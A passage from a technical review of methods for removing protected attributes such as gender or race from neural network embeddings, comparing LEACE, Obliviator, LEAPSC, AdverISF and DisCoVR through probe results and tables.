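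Long embeddings also make a weak dependence hard to distinguish from chance in a small batch. If two vectors have 128 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the distance between them is almost always between 14 and 18, so all pairs look about equally similar.

### Closed-form concept erasure

Concept erasure starts with finished embeddings and removes a labelled attribute from them. LEACE does this with a single matrix,

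P = I − Σ^(1/2) U Uᵀ Σ^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and Σ is the covariance of the embeddings. The matrix first rescales the embeddings so that their covariance is the identity. It then removes the directions U along which the group means differ, and finally undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, every group has the same mean.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states that, as a result, no linear predictor of the attribute can beat the best constant predictor under a convex loss. A linear classifier gives each embedding e a score w · e + b. Because the loss is convex, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. All groups have the same mean embedding and therefore the same average score, so a constant predictor that gives every embedding that score would do at least as well.

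The guarantee is exact on the data used to compute P and doesn't depend on any adversary's training, but it covers only linear predictors. Suppose one coordinate is always −1 or 1 in the first group and −3 or 3 in the second, with both signs equally common. Both groups have a mean of zero, so LEACE doesn't change the coordinate, but its absolute value always reveals the group. Non-linear classifiers still succeed on CelebA embeddings after LEACE, which shows that such traces also occur in practice.

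### Erasing non-linear traces

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls non-linear erasure largely an open problem. Its method learns a projection that makes the groups' embedding distributions match, since matching only the means is not enough. It also criticises earlier methods for trying to destroy information with functions that remain invertible until training has almost finished.

Akbari and colleagues tested several of those methods on tweets like Elazar and Goldberg's, and on short biographies where the task was to name the person's profession without revealing gender. They fine-tuned the language model for each task and then attacked the protected embeddings with various non-linear probes. Against the best earlier method, the strongest probe still scored 12 to 14 points above chance. Without fine-tuning, it scored 8 to 12 points above chance.

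Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, repeatedly lowers the HSIC between the embedding and the hidden attribute while keeping the HSIC with the original embedding high. They continued each run until the probes were close to chance, so the remaining task accuracy is more informative than the probe results. Task accuracy fell further when they changed the tweets so that race and sentiment were correlated. They attribute this to biased estimates of HSIC, but, as with savings and age, full independence would reduce accuracy here even with perfect estimates.

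Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder whose decoder receives the hidden attribute, as Moyer and colleagues do, but they replace the compression term with HSIC between the embedding and the attribute. Their main theorem follows from the same identity as the upper bound. If I(e; z) is zero, then

I(e; x) = H(x | z) − H(x | e, z).

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so the embedding preserves as much about the input as any embedding independent of z can, provided the rest of the information in the input is independent of the attribute. The theorem assumes that the embedding is independent of the attribute, so tests are still needed to show that the attribute is gone.

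The table gives approximate accuracies on the biographies for embeddings from four language models. Obliviator's ranges cover versions with and without profession labels. Simai and colleagues did not use these labels.

| Language model | Gender, probe | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
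| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

Simai and colleagues describe 56% as about chance. The 63% for LLaMA is well above that, so LLaMA's high profession accuracy is accompanied by gender leakage. For BERT, the evidence that this method can remove most of an attribute without an adversary is much stronger than the evidence for any of the adversarial methods tested on tweets, but the method needs a gender label for every training example.

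### A stronger attack on transmitted images

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* directly tests whether erasure resists new attackers better than adversarial training. Its system, LEAPSC, sends an embedding of a picture over a noisy channel. On CelebA, the receiver should be able to tell whether the person is smiling but not whether the person is male. An encoder trained against a fixed LEACE projection could learn to store gender in directions that the projection does not remove, much as an encoder can overpower its adversary. LEAPSC therefore recomputes the projection every five passes through the data.

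After training, the researchers attacked each encoder with an ordinary probe and then a stronger one that was wider, deeper and trained ten times as long. They repeated this for three training runs.

| Method on CelebA | Ordinary probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy mechanism | 0.564 | 0.572 |
| MaxEnt-ARL, trained against an adversary | 0.552 | 0.571 |
| LEAPSC | 0.552 | 0.535 |

The stronger probe found more gender information in the adversarially trained embedding and less in LEAPSC's. But all six accuracies are below 0.580, the accuracy of guessing gender from the smile label alone, so no method leaked measurably more than that label does, and the difference is not clear evidence in favor of erasure.

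The probes also missed information. In the main experiment, an attacker who saw only LEAPSC's predictions about smiling identified gender with 57.4% accuracy, while the probe of its embedding reached only 54.8%. The system computes those predictions from the embedding, so a good enough probe would do at least as well as the attacker.

LEAPSC isn't a pure alternative to adversaries either, because it also trains against attackers and uses gradient reversal. Switching off all its privacy terms left the probe's accuracy unchanged at 0.553, so this comparison doesn't show that erasure caused the low leakage. The rest of the system, including a compression term, stayed on.

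On FairFace, where the receiver should learn a person's gender but not their race, the stronger probe scored between 0.153 and 0.160 for all four methods tested, and the differences between methods were not significant. Guessing race from the gender label alone scores 0.189, so there was little excess leakage for any method to remove.

One adversarial method leaked more than an encoder with no privacy mechanism. A probe identified gender on CelebA with 70.6% accuracy from an encoder that used gradient reversal and adapted to the channel's noise, compared with 56.9% from the unprotected encoder. The two systems also differed in how they handled noise, so the gap may not be due to adversarial training alone.

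Applying LEACE only after training gave the lowest linear leakage: a linear probe scored 0.502, compared with 0.538 for LEAPSC in matched runs. But accuracy on smiling fell to 0.607, compared with 0.863. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes only one direction out of 128 for each smile label, so accuracy may have fallen this far because the classifier had not adapted to the altered embeddings.

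### Shuffled pairs and a Wasserstein critic

Ning and colleagues' AdverISF uses an adversary that doesn't predict either embedding. It replaces the shuffled-pair discriminator with a critic, which gives each true or shuffled pair a score. The critic is trained to make the average score of true pairs exceed that of shuffled pairs by as much as possible, while a penalty keeps its slope near 1. The largest difference that any critic with a slope of at most 1 can reach is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we could move the true pairs to give them the same distribution as the shuffled ones. This distance is zero only if the embeddings are independent.

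In the four-point example, half of the true pairs would have to move a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. Unlike mutual information, it stays finite when one continuous embedding determines the other. Ning and colleagues chose it because its gradients don't vanish when true and shuffled pairs barely overlap.

The disadvantage is that the distance depends on scale. If the encoder shrinks both embeddings tenfold, the distance falls to 0.05 while the shared information stays at 1 bit. AdverISF has penalties that pull each embedding's distribution towards a fixed one, which should limit the shrinking, although the penalty on the noise embedding is deliberately weak.

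AdverISF did best with very little data. With 30 examples of concrete, the jointly trained version had an R² of 0.496, compared with 0.270 for the variational information bottleneck, which compresses without an adversary, and 0.207 for an ordinary network. With 500 examples, the ordinary network beat both versions of AdverISF, with an R² of 0.886. On the nine new cement mixes, joint training scored 0.897, the best compression method scored 0.795, and the ordinary network scored −1.559, which is worse than always guessing the average.

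Removing the critic mainly made results vary more between runs when data were scarce, and removing the second layer was more harmful. The experiments show better prediction, but they don't test whether one embedding still contains information from the other.

### Two reconstructions

*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2026) introduces DisCoVR, a method that separates what experimental conditions share from what is specific to each. It computes a shared embedding from the input alone and a condition embedding from the input and its condition label. One decoder reconstructs the input from the shared embedding, which forces that embedding to hold useful information, and a second reconstructs it from both embeddings. DisCoVR also pulls the condition embedding towards the average shared embedding for its condition.

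DisCoVR also has an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the condition from the first reconstruction. Slavutsky and colleagues tested different weights for this adversary, using points arranged in a spiral sheet. The points were labeled by which half of the sheet they were in, with 30% of the labels wrong. The mutual information estimates are in nats.

| Adversary's weight | Label and shared embedding | Label and condition embedding | Between the embeddings |
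|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.887 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.480 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

Because so many labels are wrong, even the true position in the sheet has only about 0.055 nats of information about the label by the same estimate. Without the adversary, nearly all of that information ended up in the wrong embedding, so the two reconstructions alone did not separate the factors. With a moderate adversary, the information still stayed in the wrong embedding.

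The second reconstruction helped preserve cell type in an experiment on 13,999 blood cells, about half of them stimulated with interferon. Slavutsky and colleagues clustered the shared embeddings and scored how well the clusters matched the true groups, from 0 to 1. Adding an adversary to an earlier autoencoder lowered the match with stimulation from 0.187 to 0.002, but also lowered the match with cell type, which the embedding should preserve, from 0.702 to 0.406. DisCoVR scored 0.002 for stimulation and 0.716 for cell type. As with the speaker embeddings, however, a probe might still find traces of stimulation that clustering misses.

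The mutual information estimates are also unreliable as measures of leakage. For one rival method on the spiral data, two standard estimators gave 2.63 and 0.31 nats for the information shared by the embeddings, though they ranked the methods similarly. On face images, DisCoVR took 110 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 44 to 75 seconds for the other methods.

### What cross-prediction still offers

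None of these studies tested its method against two cross-predicting disentanglers, so there is no direct evidence that the replacements leak less. The best results against new probes come from methods that need labels for what they remove. Such labels often don't exist for lighting, room acoustics or measurement noise. Ning and colleagues make this argument for materials science, where all the data in an experiment may come from a single set-up.

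Adversarial disentanglers also need no assumptions about how the embeddings are distributed. Moyer and colleagues add normally distributed noise to their embeddings, and Slavutsky and colleagues assume normal distributions for both embeddings. These choices make the penalties easy to calculate but restrict what the encoder can represent.

Covariance, HSIC and the Wasserstein critic can also compare two embeddings without nuisance labels, so they are the closest substitutes for disentanglers. The table assumes a well-chosen kernel and perfectly trained networks.

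| Penalty on e1 and e2 | Detects e2 = e1² | Detects the four-point dependence | Opponent to train | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | No | No | None | Linear relations only |
| Two disentanglers | Yes | No | Two networks | Respond only to changes in the mean |
| HSIC | Yes | Yes | None | Depends on kernel width and batch size |
| Wasserstein critic | Yes | Yes | One network | Depends on the scale of the embeddings |

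Disentanglers have a clear advantage over covariance penalties, but a less clear one over HSIC. HSIC needs no labels or assumed distributions, detects more kinds of dependence and avoids the minimax game. Disentanglers may still work better when the embeddings are long and related in complicated ways, because they can learn which coordinates matter, whereas a fixed kernel treats all coordinates alike.
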